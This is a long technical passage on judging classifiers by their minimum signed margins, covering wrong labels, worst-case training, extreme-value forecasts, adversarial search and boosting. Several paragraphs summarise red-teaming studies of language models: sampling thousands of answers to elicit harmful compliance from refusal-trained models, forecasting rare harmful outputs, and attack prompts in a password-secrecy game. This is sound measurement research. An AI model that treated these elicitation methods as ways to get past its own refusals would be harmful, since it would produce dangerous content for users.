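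AI models can help check labels, but their reliability varies with the images. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On ImageNet images selected for being hard, 86% of the labels they rejected were wrong, and they found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them, a human annotator found wrong labels on 14 of 140 images, and the two models together caught only one of the 14.

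### The dispute over worst-case training

Researchers have debated the same weakness in classifier training. Boser and colleagues pointed out that maximum-margin training minimises the largest loss on any training object, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss.

In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) argue for the maximal loss when the data contain a few rare kinds of objects. In face detection, most non-face pictures look nothing like a face, but a watermelon has the right shape and may have marks that resemble eyes. If such pictures make up 0.5% of the data, a classifier with a 0.5% error rate could get every one of them wrong. They reason that the common examples rule out most candidate classifiers, so a few rare ones may be enough to choose among those that remain. This works only if training requires the classifier to classify those few correctly.

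A small version of their mathematical example shows the difference. In one class, 99% of objects lie at (0.1, 1) and 1% at (0.1, −0.2). The other class is the first reflected through the origin.

| Classifier | Margin on common objects | Margin on rare objects | Error rate | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the second measurement | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1% | −0.2 |
| Uses only the first measurement | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 |

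Ordinary training is slow to find the classifier without errors because it rarely samples the 1% of objects that would identify it. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that ordinary training needs on the order of 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 steps here. Their method samples objects with high losses more often and needs on the order of 1/0.1 + 1/0.01 = 110 steps, leaving out logarithmic factors.

They also collected about 274,000 small pictures, 28,000 of them faces. They trained the same network in both ways on nine tenths of the pictures and tested it on the rest. Their method reached a test error of 0.14% after 27 passes through the data, while ordinary training was still at 0.35% after 14,000. But they had first trained a network in the ordinary way and deleted every picture it got wrong, about 8,000. This probably removed most of the mislabelled pictures, so the experiment shows little about how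 the maximal loss performs when some labels are wrong.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler concede that a single outlier can make the result meaningless, and suggest two remedies. One is to train on a small random sample that is likely to miss the outliers. If there is one outlier among 100,000 objects, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. But their guarantee that the sample will still contain enough rare objects requires about 4,600 of them in the full set. The other remedy is to ignore the K objects with the largest losses during training, which amounts to minimising the (K+1)-th largest loss.

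Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, propose averaging the k largest losses as a compromise. With k = 1 this is the maximal loss, and with k equal to the number of objects it is the ordinary average. On two artificial data sets with 200 points and an outlier, k = 10 gave a boundary closer to the best possible one than either extreme did. They also trained linear classifiers on eight benchmark data sets, choosing k on separate validation data, and averaged the test error over ten random splits. Four of the results with the logistic loss follow.

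| Data set | Maximal loss | Average loss | Average of the k largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 22.4% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| Australian | 19.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Spambase | 21.3% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Phoneme | 28.7% | 25.5% | 24.2% |

Minimising the average loss gave a lower error rate than minimising the maximal loss on all eight data sets. Minimising the average of the k largest losses did at least as well as either, which is not surprising, since both are special cases of it and the researchers tuned k. These results are all error rates, so they are good evidence that minimising the maximal loss is a poor way to get a low error rate on noisy data, but not evidence about whether a finished classifier with a deep error is acceptable.

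Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range*, object that averaging the k largest losses only dilutes an outlier. They drop the m largest losses and average the rest of the k largest. According to the later version, *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (2021), this can completely eliminate the influence of outliers if their proportion is known. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) relies on similar knowledge. In its tests with 1% and 5% of labels flipped, the filter's cut-off matches the flipped share exactly. Outside such tests, the share of wrong labels is hard to know. Even for ImageNet, which has been checked more thoroughly than almost any other test set, the estimates above run from 6% to 20%.

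*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes the disagreement as a choice between two attitudes. An optimistic method treats the bad cases as correctable contamination, and a pessimistic one treats them as a warning of what may happen in use. In experiments on images and on models that predict human preferences, the best method depended on the task, the performance measure and the validation data. Inspecting a particular test object often settles which attitude is right for it, whereas the size of its loss or margin cannot.

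### Summaries that depend on more than one object

A tester can also replace the minimum with a summary that does not depend entirely on a single bad label. The table gives several such summaries for A, B and C, before and after correcting A's worst object. Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class where the classifier does worst. Its values are calculated on the assumption that each class originally has five objects and that all the misclassified objects belong to the same class.

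| Summary | Original label: A | B | C | Corrected label: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −3.0 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Second-smallest margin | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Mean of the 2 worst | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Mean of the 3 worst | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the second- and third-worst | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
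| Worst-class accuracy | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

The second-smallest margin is the only summary that the correction leaves unchanged for all three classifiers. More generally, if at most k − 1 labels are wrong, then at least one of the k lowest margins has a correct label, so wrong labels alone cannot make the k-th smallest margin low. But this summary also leaves out up to k − 1 real failures, however negative their margins are. For example, the second-smallest margin puts A first even if A's error is genuine. Anyone who uses this summary has to justify k, ideally with an estimate of how many labels in this test set are wrong.

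A low percentile is the kth-smallest margin, with k set as a share of the test set. The 20th percentile of ten margins is the second-smallest, and the 1st percentile of 10,000 margins is the 100th-smallest. Percentiles are easier to compare across test sets of different sizes than the minimum, which can only fall or stay the same as a test set grows. But the 1st percentile can miss a class that makes up less than 1% of the objects, even if the classifier gets every object in that class wrong. The result also depends on how the software computes percentiles. Many programs interpolate between neighbouring values, and one common rule puts A's 10th percentile at 1.5 instead of −3.0, which would move A from last place to first.

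The mean of the k worst margins uses more of the bad cases than the minimum does, so it can distinguish a classifier with one slight error from a classifier with ten. Holland and Tanabe explain that the equivalent measure in finance is the expected shortfall, or conditional value-at-risk. But an outlier still contributes its full margin divided by k. If A's error had a margin of −300, the mean of its three worst margins would be about −99. Comfortable margins can also offset a failure, so A ranks last with k = 2 and first with k = 3. Dropping the worst object before averaging removes an outlier, but it can also remove a real failure. The user therefore has to justify both the number of objects dropped and the number averaged.

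Worst-class accuracy reveals when a classifier does well overall by neglecting one class. If 990 of 1,000 bearings are healthy, a classifier that calls every bearing healthy has an error rate of 1% and a worst-class accuracy of 0%. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes*, recommend reporting several worst-case measures of this kind, because a single number gives an incomplete picture even on a fixed test set. Worst-class accuracy does not measure the depth of the errors, and it can miss a failing group inside a class, such as the bearings from one supplier. In a class of only five objects, one wrong label can change the accuracy by 20 percentage points. Anyone who reports worst-class accuracy also has to explain why the classes are the right groups to compare.

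Testers can easily publish the ten lowest margins of each classifier, with a short description of each object, next to whichever summary they prefer. A reader can then see whether a poor result comes from one strange object or from many ordinary ones.

### A rule to fix before seeing the results

Testers may look for excuses only when a result disappoints them. A developer who finds that the worst object is a bag of crisps, as in the Kenwood case, may decide that such pictures are untypical and delete this one. The minimum margin would then improve, but the detector would be no safer. To prevent this, testers can write down the following rule before they compute any margins.

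1. State which inputs the classifier must handle, which faults in the data can also occur in use, and which summary will decide the comparison.
2. Inspect a fixed number of the worst objects from every candidate, for example 20 each, and mix them with randomly chosen objects. Do not stop early because the result has improved.
3. Have at least three people label each object without seeing its original label, the predictions or the margins. Include some objects whose labels are certain, to measure how often the reviewers are wrong. Ask an expert when the classes are hard to tell apart.
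4. Correct a label only if a majority agrees on the new one. If the reviewers can't decide, keep the object and report the result for each plausible label.
5. Remove an object only if it fails the written description of the inputs, and apply the same test to the rest of the test set, including the objects that the classifiers get right.
6. Recompute the margins of every candidate, and publish the results before and after the changes, with a list of the changed objects.

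The random objects in step 2 matter because wrong labels can make a classifier look better as well as worse. Northcutt and colleagues found 1,428 ImageNet images for which the crowd workers agreed on a different label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first of the 34 classifiers with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. A classifier that has learned the labellers' mistakes has positive margins on such images, so a search of its worst objects would miss them.

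## What the minimum says about objects not yet tested

Even if every label is right, the minimum signed margin describes only the objects that the tester collected. Users will apply the classifier to other objects, and some of them may lie farther on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

### Larger test sets have lower minimums

Adding objects to a test set never raises its minimum. To see how fast it can fall, suppose a classifier's signed margins follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Its error rate is then 0.135%. The table gives the average minimum over many test sets of the same size and how much the minimum varies between them. The last column gives the standard error of the error rate, which is the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n objects.

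| Test objects | Expected minimum | Standard deviation of the minimum | True error rate | Standard error of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.135% | 0.37 points |
| 10,000 | −0.85 | 0.30 | 0.135% | 0.037 points |
| 1,000,000 | −1.86 | 0.25 | 0.135% | 0.0037 points |

The standard error falls to a tenth each time the test set grows a hundredfold, so the measured error rate converges to 0.135%. The minimum keeps falling without limit, because a normal distribution has no lowest value. Holland and Tanabe note a similar problem with worst-case losses. If we guess the mean of a normal variable and the loss is the squared distance between our guess and a draw, the worst possible loss is infinite for every guess, so we can't use it to choose between guesses. Real margins usually have a lower bound. In the maximum norm, for instance, no two images with pixels between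 0 and 1 are more than 1 apart. But this bound is much the same for every classifier, so it doesn't show which is better.

Minimums from test sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. A worse classifier, with a mean margin of 2.5 and the same standard deviation, has an error rate of 0.62%. On 100 objects its expected minimum is −0.01, which looks better than the first classifier's −0.85 on 10,000. The simplest fix is to test both classifiers on the same objects. If that is impossible, the tester can draw many random subsets of the smaller size from the larger test set and average their minimums. For classifier A, whose ten margins are nine of 2.0 and one of −3.0, half of all subsets of five contain the object with margin −3.0, so the average minimum is −0.5.

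The same effect appears in tests of language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only the answer the model rated most likely. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of requests to Llama and 63.9% of requests to Qwen. A worst-of-n result therefore means little unless n is reported with it.

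### Two results that need no distribution

Suppose a tester has measured n test objects and then draws one more from the same source. Before anyone looks at the margins, each of the n + 1 objects is equally likely to have the lowest margin. The probability that the new object's margin falls below the old minimum is therefore 1/(n + 1) whatever the shape of the distribution, or slightly less if ties are possible. For the four bearings it is 1/5, and for 10,000 test objects it is about 0.01%.

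The argument extends to any number of new objects. The lowest margin among n tested and m new objects belongs to a new one with probability m/(n + m). After a test on 10,000 objects, the next 10,000 have a 50% chance of containing one below the observed minimum, and the next million have a 99% chance. So if a system will handle far more objects than it was tested on, we should expect some of them to have margins below the test minimum.

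The figure of 1/(n + 1) is an average over lucky and unlucky test sets. To allow for an unlucky one, let t be the margin that a share q of all objects falls below. More than a share q lies below the observed minimum only if the minimum is above t, and for that all n test objects must lie above t. The probability of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives

```
q  =  1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of future objects fall below the observed minimum, or 0.03% for n = 10,000. Doctors use the same formula for complications they haven't seen yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives it for n above 30 and advises surgeons to keep it in mind when someone reports a complication rate of zero. Classifier C got all ten of its test objects right, but ten is too few for this formula. The exact version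 gives an upper limit of 26% on C's error rate.

Nuclear engineers use the formula in reverse to find a value that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of simulated accidents will stay within. The worst of 59 simulations provides one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. In Hallee and Metzroth (2017), *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, this value tends to overshoot the true 95th percentile substantially, because the guarantee assumes so little about the distribution. For a standard normal distribution, the estimate is 2.313 and the true value is 1.645. A tester who distrusts the lowest margin, perhaps because the label may be wrong, can use the second-lowest instead. A new object falls below it with probability 2/(n + 1), and the 95% limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

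These results hold only if the test objects and future objects come from the same source and the developer fixed the classifier before seeing the test objects. If a developer tries fifty classifiers on one test set and keeps the one with the highest minimum, the test objects are no longer exchangeable with new ones, and the probability that the next object's margin falls below that minimum is greater than 1/(n + 1). Deleting awkward objects from the test set has the same effect, unless the system will also reject such objects in use.

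Neither result limits how far below the minimum a future object's margin may fall. Suppose one object in 10,000 has a margin of −50, while all the others follow the normal distribution above. A test set of 10,000 objects has a 37% chance of containing none of these rare objects. In that case the minimum will be around −0.85, the same as if they did not exist. It is still true that at most 0.03% of objects fall below the minimum, but some of those objects have a margin of −50.

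### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics for estimating how bad unseen cases may be, such as how high a river may rise in a century when the records cover thirty years. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, stress that data alone give no information about regions without data, so any such estimate needs an assumption. The usual assumption is that, far enough out, the tail of the distribution follows a family of curves called the generalised Pareto distribution. Most well-known distributions satisfy this assumption.

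For low margins, the method works as follows. Choose a threshold u such that a small share s of the test objects has margins below it. Use those margins to estimate a scale σ and a shape γ. The margin that a much smaller share p of objects falls below is then approximately

```
t(p)  =  u − (σ/γ) · [ (s/p)^γ − 1 ]       if γ is not 0
t(p)  =  u − σ · ln(s/p)                   if γ = 0
```

If γ is negative, the margins have a lower bound. If γ is 0, the lower tail decays exponentially. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large negative margins are much more common.

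In the normal example, a tester with 10,000 objects might use the 100 lowest margins, so s is 1%. In a typical test set, these margins fall below u = 0.67 by an average of 0.34. If we keep σ at 0.34, we can forecast the margin that one object in a million falls below.

| Shape γ | Forecast for one object in a million |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1.4 |
| 0 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | −4.5 |

The true value is −1.75. An estimate of γ from 100 margins has a standard error of about 0.1, so chance alone could move the tester from one row to the next. Using more margins reduces this noise, but the extra margins lie closer to the middle of the distribution, where the approximation is worse. Engelke and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between bias and variance.

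Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of forecast on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured the probability p that a query gets a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Like a signed margin, p shows how close a system is to failure even when it hasn't failed. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), and plotted each score against the logarithm of the share of queries above it. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in a set of 100 to 1,000 queries, which amounts to assuming γ = 0, and extended the line to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

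When they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, and were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores and calculated its expected maximum, much as we did for the margins above. This method was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while the line underestimated it 34% of the time. Estimating a minimum margin from the mean and standard deviation of all the margins therefore seems unwise, since typical objects may be a poor guide to extreme ones.

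Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the same method did worse on prompts written by real users. For prompts marked as toxic, they used the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word as the score, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They attribute such failures to a tail that isn't a straight line as far out as the forecast goes, or to a test set that lacks the kinds of input that produce the highest scores. Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because it tends to make this method's forecasts too high. The two studies may differ because Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a given substance from a single instruction, whereas users write many kinds of prompt.

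Schwarzer and Niekum also built a case where the second assumption usually fails. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, 0.32% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, and a set of 891 usually contains at least one. They then retrained the model to make its tail easier to forecast, which cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords. A developer can do this, but someone assessing a finished classifier can't.

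A tester can check the straight-line or Pareto assumption by repeating the forecast with the 50, 100 and 200 lowest margins to see whether it stays about the same. A stronger check is to hide part of the data. With 10,000 margins, the tester can forecast the minimum of 9,000 from a random 1,000, compare it with the actual value, and repeat this for many random splits. This also reveals kinds of objects that are rare in the full test set, but not those missing from it. Wrong labels and failed distance searches need attention first, since either can produce several of the lowest margins and thus determine the whole fit.

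Extreme-value theory has been used for longer in work on the distance of a single object. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the CLEVER score fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the largest gradients sampled near an object, and uses that limit to estimate the steepest slope nearby. The scores that Siedel and colleagues found to be too high are another reason not to treat an extrapolated extreme as a guarantee.

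### Searching for bad objects

A tester can search for bad objects instead of waiting for them to turn up. In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019) built programs that choose each test image based on the classifier's earlier answers. The images were computer renderings of 3D objects from ShapeNet, which has 55 classes. For each class, the researchers took the object that the classifier recognised most confidently. The programs could then change nine features of the scene, such as lighting and camera position, within the ranges used in training. One program used reinforcement learning, which makes successful choices more likely over time. The other used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of where the classifier does badly. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the true class.

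| Classifier | Search method | Start | After 100 steps | After 300 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

These figures average the result of one search per object, so they are not minimums over all objects, and they are neither accuracies nor distances. But they show how much a search can reveal about objects that a classifier seems to handle well, and how much the result depends on the search. Reinforcement learning had found nothing after 100 steps, but after 500 it had found near-total failure of AlexNet.

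In another experiment, the researchers trained ResNet34 without any views from far above or below. The search found both gaps as two clusters of misclassified images. Such clusters are more useful to a developer than a single worst object, because they suggest what training data to add. Some failures may be unavoidable, however. Barrels and bowls were among the easiest classes to attack, and Shu and colleagues explain that they look very similar from below.

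Later work has applied search to cases where nobody can render new objects. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) looks for confident errors in unlabelled data. The method estimates how much each object must change before the prediction changes, and a person then labels the objects that need unusually little change for predictions of the same confidence. This found more errors than the classifier's confidence predicted, and more than competing methods did. It is less suited to finding the worst object, because an error with a very negative margin needs a large change and the method looks for small ones.

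### Searched and sampled minimums

A sampled minimum estimates the worst margin in n ordinary uses, while a searched minimum shows that at least one input the search could reach has a margin that low or lower. The two can differ enormously. With 100 settings for each of nine features, a single ShapeNet object has 10¹⁸ possible images, and the worst of them may never occur in use. Jones and colleagues make this point about optimising for failures in language models. They add that a search may also miss failures that ordinary use would reveal, because it covers the wrong kinds of input or gets stuck.

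Whether to use a sampled or a searched minimum depends on where the inputs come from. A workshop's bearings are not made to fool its classifier, so a sampled minimum is a reasonable guide there. Someone smuggling a gun will look for a way past the detector, so a sampled minimum would understate the risk. The results 1/(n + 1) and 3/n do not apply to a searched minimum, because the search selects objects for their low margins. Two classifiers' searched minimums are comparable only if the tester used the same search space and effort for both, and even then one may look better only because it is harder to search.

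Importance sampling uses a search for likely failures to estimate the error rate in ordinary use. The tester samples more of the objects that are likely to fail, then weights each one by its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the sample. Suppose 1% of scenes in ordinary use have very strong lighting, and the tester makes them half of a test set of 1,000. If the classifier gets 100 of these 500 scenes wrong and none of the rest, each error has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimated error rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%.

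Angell and colleagues altered language models' internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the answers to correct for the change. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The same weights can be used to estimate the share of objects with a margin below −2, or below any other value. They can't correct the minimum, because the lowest margin in the sample is the same whatever its weight.

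### When the data change

Suppose the kinds of object stay the same but their frequencies change, with no kind becoming more than ten times as common as it was in the test. The share of objects with margins below the sampled minimum can then grow at most tenfold, so the 95% upper limit on that share for 10,000 test objects rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. A minimum found by search doesn't change, as long as the search covered every object that can occur.

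New kinds of object are a worse problem, because no calculation from the old test set covers them. Schwarzer and Niekum used test prompts from only the mildest of their attack families to forecast the worst result on the others, which raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of difference and still have extremes that are arbitrarily far apart. A search also cannot test changes outside its search space. The ShapeNet programs, for example, could change the lighting but could not add fog.

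A shift in the inputs can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) reports on a digit classifier given random inputs from several distributions, where the correct answer was always 6. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every distribution except Student's t, which has heavy tails. The average score margin of the worst 20% of inputs also distinguished the other distributions. It was largest for the uniform distribution, smaller for the lognormal and Weibull distributions, and negative only for Student's t.

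The rule for m new objects can be used to test for such changes in use if someone finds out the objects' true classes. If nothing has changed, the chance that at least one of the next 100 objects falls below the minimum of 10,000 test objects is 100/10,100, or about 1%. Seeing one among those 100 is therefore a reason to suspect that the objects now come from a different source.

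## Comparing classifiers: does a larger minimum margin go with fewer errors?

People usually measure minimum signed margins to choose between classifiers, and many hope that the classifier with the larger minimum will also make fewer errors. To test this, they first need comparable minimums.

### Rules for a fair comparison

A difference between two minimums tells us something about the classifiers only if the tester does the following.

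1. Test every candidate on the same objects, and apply every label correction to all of them.
2. Use one norm, and measure changes in the same input units, before any rescaling that a classifier does internally.
3. Use the same distance method with the same effort, and the same definition of distance for misclassified objects. If the method gives only bounds, report the range for each minimum.
4. Fix the list of candidates before looking at the test objects. Anyone who picks the best of many candidates on one test set needs a second test set to judge the winner.

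Input scaling also matters in theory. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) study how the margins of linear classifiers limit their error rates. Margins grow in proportion to the inputs, so the limit depends on γ/R, where γ is the margin and R is the largest distance of any input from the origin. Rescaling all measurements by the same factor doesn't change this ratio. But the ratio can't correct for differences in how two classifiers rescale individual measurements, so the second rule is still necessary.

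Besides the minimum, a tester should report the number of test objects, the error rate, the ten lowest margins and some measure of how far typical objects lie from the boundary. The last item is needed because two classifiers whose margins differ only in scale have the same error rate but different minimums. For example, if classifier D's signed margins are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, as in the earlier example, and each of E's margins is a tenth of D's, then the error rates are equal but E's minimum is ten times closer to zero.

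| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| Expected minimum on 10,000 test objects | −0.85 | −0.085 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 99.4% | 2.3% |

E has the larger minimum margin only because its boundary runs close to every object, including the ones it misclassifies. A reader could see this from the average distance to the boundary, which is 0.3 for E and 3 for the other classifier.

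It is also hard to tell whether a difference between two minimums is due to chance. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which draws new test sets of the same size from the original, with replacement. It works poorly here because about 63% of the new sets contain the worst object and so have the same minimum. A tester with 10,000 objects can instead split them into ten parts of 1,000 and count how often each classifier has the larger minimum. If the two were equally likely to win each part, a given classifier would win nine or more with probability 1.1%. However, this compares minimums over 1,000 objects, and the order could differ over 10,000.

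### How training raises the minimum

A direct test of whether a larger minimum margin goes with fewer errors would rank many trained classifiers by their minimum margin on one half of the test objects and by their error rate on the other half. Using the same half for both would link the two rankings automatically, because the minimum is negative only if the classifier makes an error. None of the studies below does this. Most measure margins on training objects and errors on test objects.

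Maximum-margin algorithms raise the minimum training margin on purpose, but ordinary training can also raise it as a side effect. Logistic regression gives each training object a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score margin, the signed distance to the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the total penalty. For two objects that lie 1 and 2 units from the boundary on the correct side, the nearer object's penalty is about 2.5 times the other's when the weight vector has length 1, and about 22,000 times when it has length 10.

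Once the classifier gets every training object right, lengthening the weights always reduces the penalties further, so the weights keep growing. Almost all of the remaining penalty then comes from the nearest objects, and each step turns the boundary away from them. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018, as Wu and Yu restate the theorem, that for almost all data sets with two classes that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with small steps converges to the direction of the support vector machine from any starting point. Convergence is slow, because when the nearest object is 1 unit from the boundary, each extra unit of weight length takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

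If the weights begin at zero and the boundary passes through the origin, the first training step gives the largest possible average signed margin, because it points along the average of the training objects after the signs of the second class's measurements are reversed. Training then moves towards the largest minimum margin, so we should expect the average to fall on the way.

*Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers* (Olfat and Aswani, 2018) gives an example of how this can increase the error rate. Half of the first class lies at (10, 0), a quarter at (1, 2) and a quarter at (1, −2). The second class is the first reflected through the origin. Suppose the training sample contains equal numbers of first-class objects at (10, 0) and (1, 2), with their reflections, and happens to contain none at (1, −2).

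| | After the first step | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the weights | (11, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Margin of objects at (10, 0) | 9.84 | 4.47 |
| Margin of objects at (1, 2) | 1.34 | 2.24 |
| Margin of objects at (1, −2), absent from training | 0.63 | −1.34 |
| Minimum training margin | 1.34 | 2.24 |
| Average training margin | 5.59 | 3.35 |
| Error rate on new objects | 0% | 25% |

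From the first classifier to the second, the minimum training margin rises, but the error rate on new objects also rises, from 0% to 25%. On a test set that contains all three kinds of object, the minimum signed margin falls from 0.63 to −1.34, so in this example only the test minimum ranks the two classifiers correctly.

Olfat and Aswani get the classifier in the first column by adding a reward for a high average score margin to the support vector machine, and they chose the strength of that reward to suit the example. The failure also requires an unlucky sample, in which all the training objects near the boundary fall on the same side. With ten such objects per class, paired as in their construction, the chance of this is about 0.2%. If some fall on each side, the maximum-margin classifier uses only the first measurement and makes no errors.

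Their theoretical argument for the average is weaker than the example. They prove an upper limit on the error rate in which 1 − J/c can replace part of K, the share of training objects with score margins of at most γ. Here J is the average score margin and c is the largest possible score. But each object counted in K contributes at least 1 − γ/c to the replacement, and every other object contributes at least zero. If γ is a tenth of c, the replacement is therefore at most 10% smaller than K.

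### Wu and Yu's case for the average

Wu and Yu's experiment with handwritten zeros and ones follows this path on real data, with the minimum margin rising while the average fell. The average fell on both the training and test objects, so more training made the digits easier to attack, although the test error never rose. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, the nearest boundary point to x is x − (w·x / ‖w‖²)w, so Wu and Yu could draw the smallest successful attack at each stage of training, and the changes became steadily harder to see.

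They then trained a logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network on the MNIST digits and again on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Minimum and average again moved in opposite directions, except that the average for the convolutional network on digits stayed between 0.94 and 1.08. For the networks, they estimated distances from score gaps and sampled gradients, much as the CLEVER score does, using 500 randomly chosen images. The resulting minimums are much less reliable than the exact values for zeros and ones.

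Wu and Yu conclude that the average margin is a better indicator of robustness than the minimum, and propose rewarding a large average margin during training. Their reward counts only correctly classified objects and stops growing once an object is far enough from the boundary. A second term penalises steepness to keep the Lipschitz constant close to 1. The table compares ordinary training, the steepness penalty alone, and both terms together. The last column gives robust accuracy in the Euclidean norm at the largest ε they tried (2.0 for digits and 0.4 for photographs).

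| Network | Training | Accuracy | Average margin | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, digits | Ordinary | 98.2% | 0.80 | 5.1% |
| | Steepness penalty | 96.0% | 1.36 | 34.1% |
| | Both terms | 96.0% | 1.41 | 38.4% |
| One hidden layer, photographs | Ordinary | 54.0% | 0.17 | 10.0% |
| | Steepness penalty | 50.1% | 0.45 | 32.6% |
| | Both terms | 50.4% | 0.54 | 35.7% |
| Convolutional, digits | Ordinary | 99.1% | 1.01 | 87.5% |
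| | Steepness penalty | 99.3% | 1.34 | 27.0% |
| | Both terms | 99.3% | 1.40 | 97.3% |

For the networks with one hidden layer, a larger average margin went with higher robust accuracy, but ordinary accuracy was two to four points lower. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from the steepness penalty, which accounted for about 88% of it on the photographs, so the reward for a larger average margin added little.

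The figures for the convolutional network can't all be right. If 87.5% of the digits lie more than 2 units from the boundary, the average margin must be at least 1.75, but the table gives 1.01. With both terms, the average must be at least 1.95, but the table gives 1.40. Either the attack missed closer boundary points or the distance estimates are much too low. The attack is a plausible cause, because the ordinary network's robust accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 87.5% as ε doubled from 1 to 2, although an average margin near 1 implies that many digits lie within 2 units of the boundary. Taken at face value, the rows also contradict the conclusion, since the ordinary network has a smaller average margin than the one with the steepness penalty but more than three times its robust accuracy.

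The experiments support only the claim that ordinary training can raise the minimum while bringing typical objects closer to the boundary, so the minimum alone isn't enough to judge how well typical objects resist attack. They don't show that raising the average lowers the minimum, because Wu and Yu give only average margins for the regularised networks. They also don't show that the reward beats other defences. On photographs, with a network of five convolutional layers, adversarial training had higher robust accuracy than the reward at ε = 0.2 (61.8% against 57.9%) and lower at 0.4 (47.0% against 50.0%). The reward did have the advantage of taking hardly any longer than ordinary training.

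### The dispute over boosting

Researchers had argued about minimum training margins long before, in work on boosting. A boosted classifier takes a weighted vote among many simple classifiers, such as small decision trees. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, adds one simple classifier at a time and concentrates on the training objects that the current vote classifies least well. In early experiments, the test error surprisingly kept falling after the training error had reached zero, even though each added classifier made the vote more complicated.

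Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee offered an explanation in 1998. They defined an object's margin as the weight of the votes for its true class minus the weight of the votes against it, with all weights adding up to 1, so the margin lies between −1 and 1. Extra rounds of AdaBoost kept raising this margin on the training objects. The margin is a distance in the space of votes, measured in the maximum norm, and does not directly measure how far the input would have to change to alter the prediction.

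Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, set out the limits on the error rate that followed. Let m be the number of training objects, |H| the number of simple classifiers available as voters, and K(θ) the share of training objects with margins below θ. With A(θ) = ln|H| · ln m / (θ²m), and a constant c that may differ from line to line, the limits are

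```
Schapire and colleagues:   error ≤ K(θ) + c·√A(θ)
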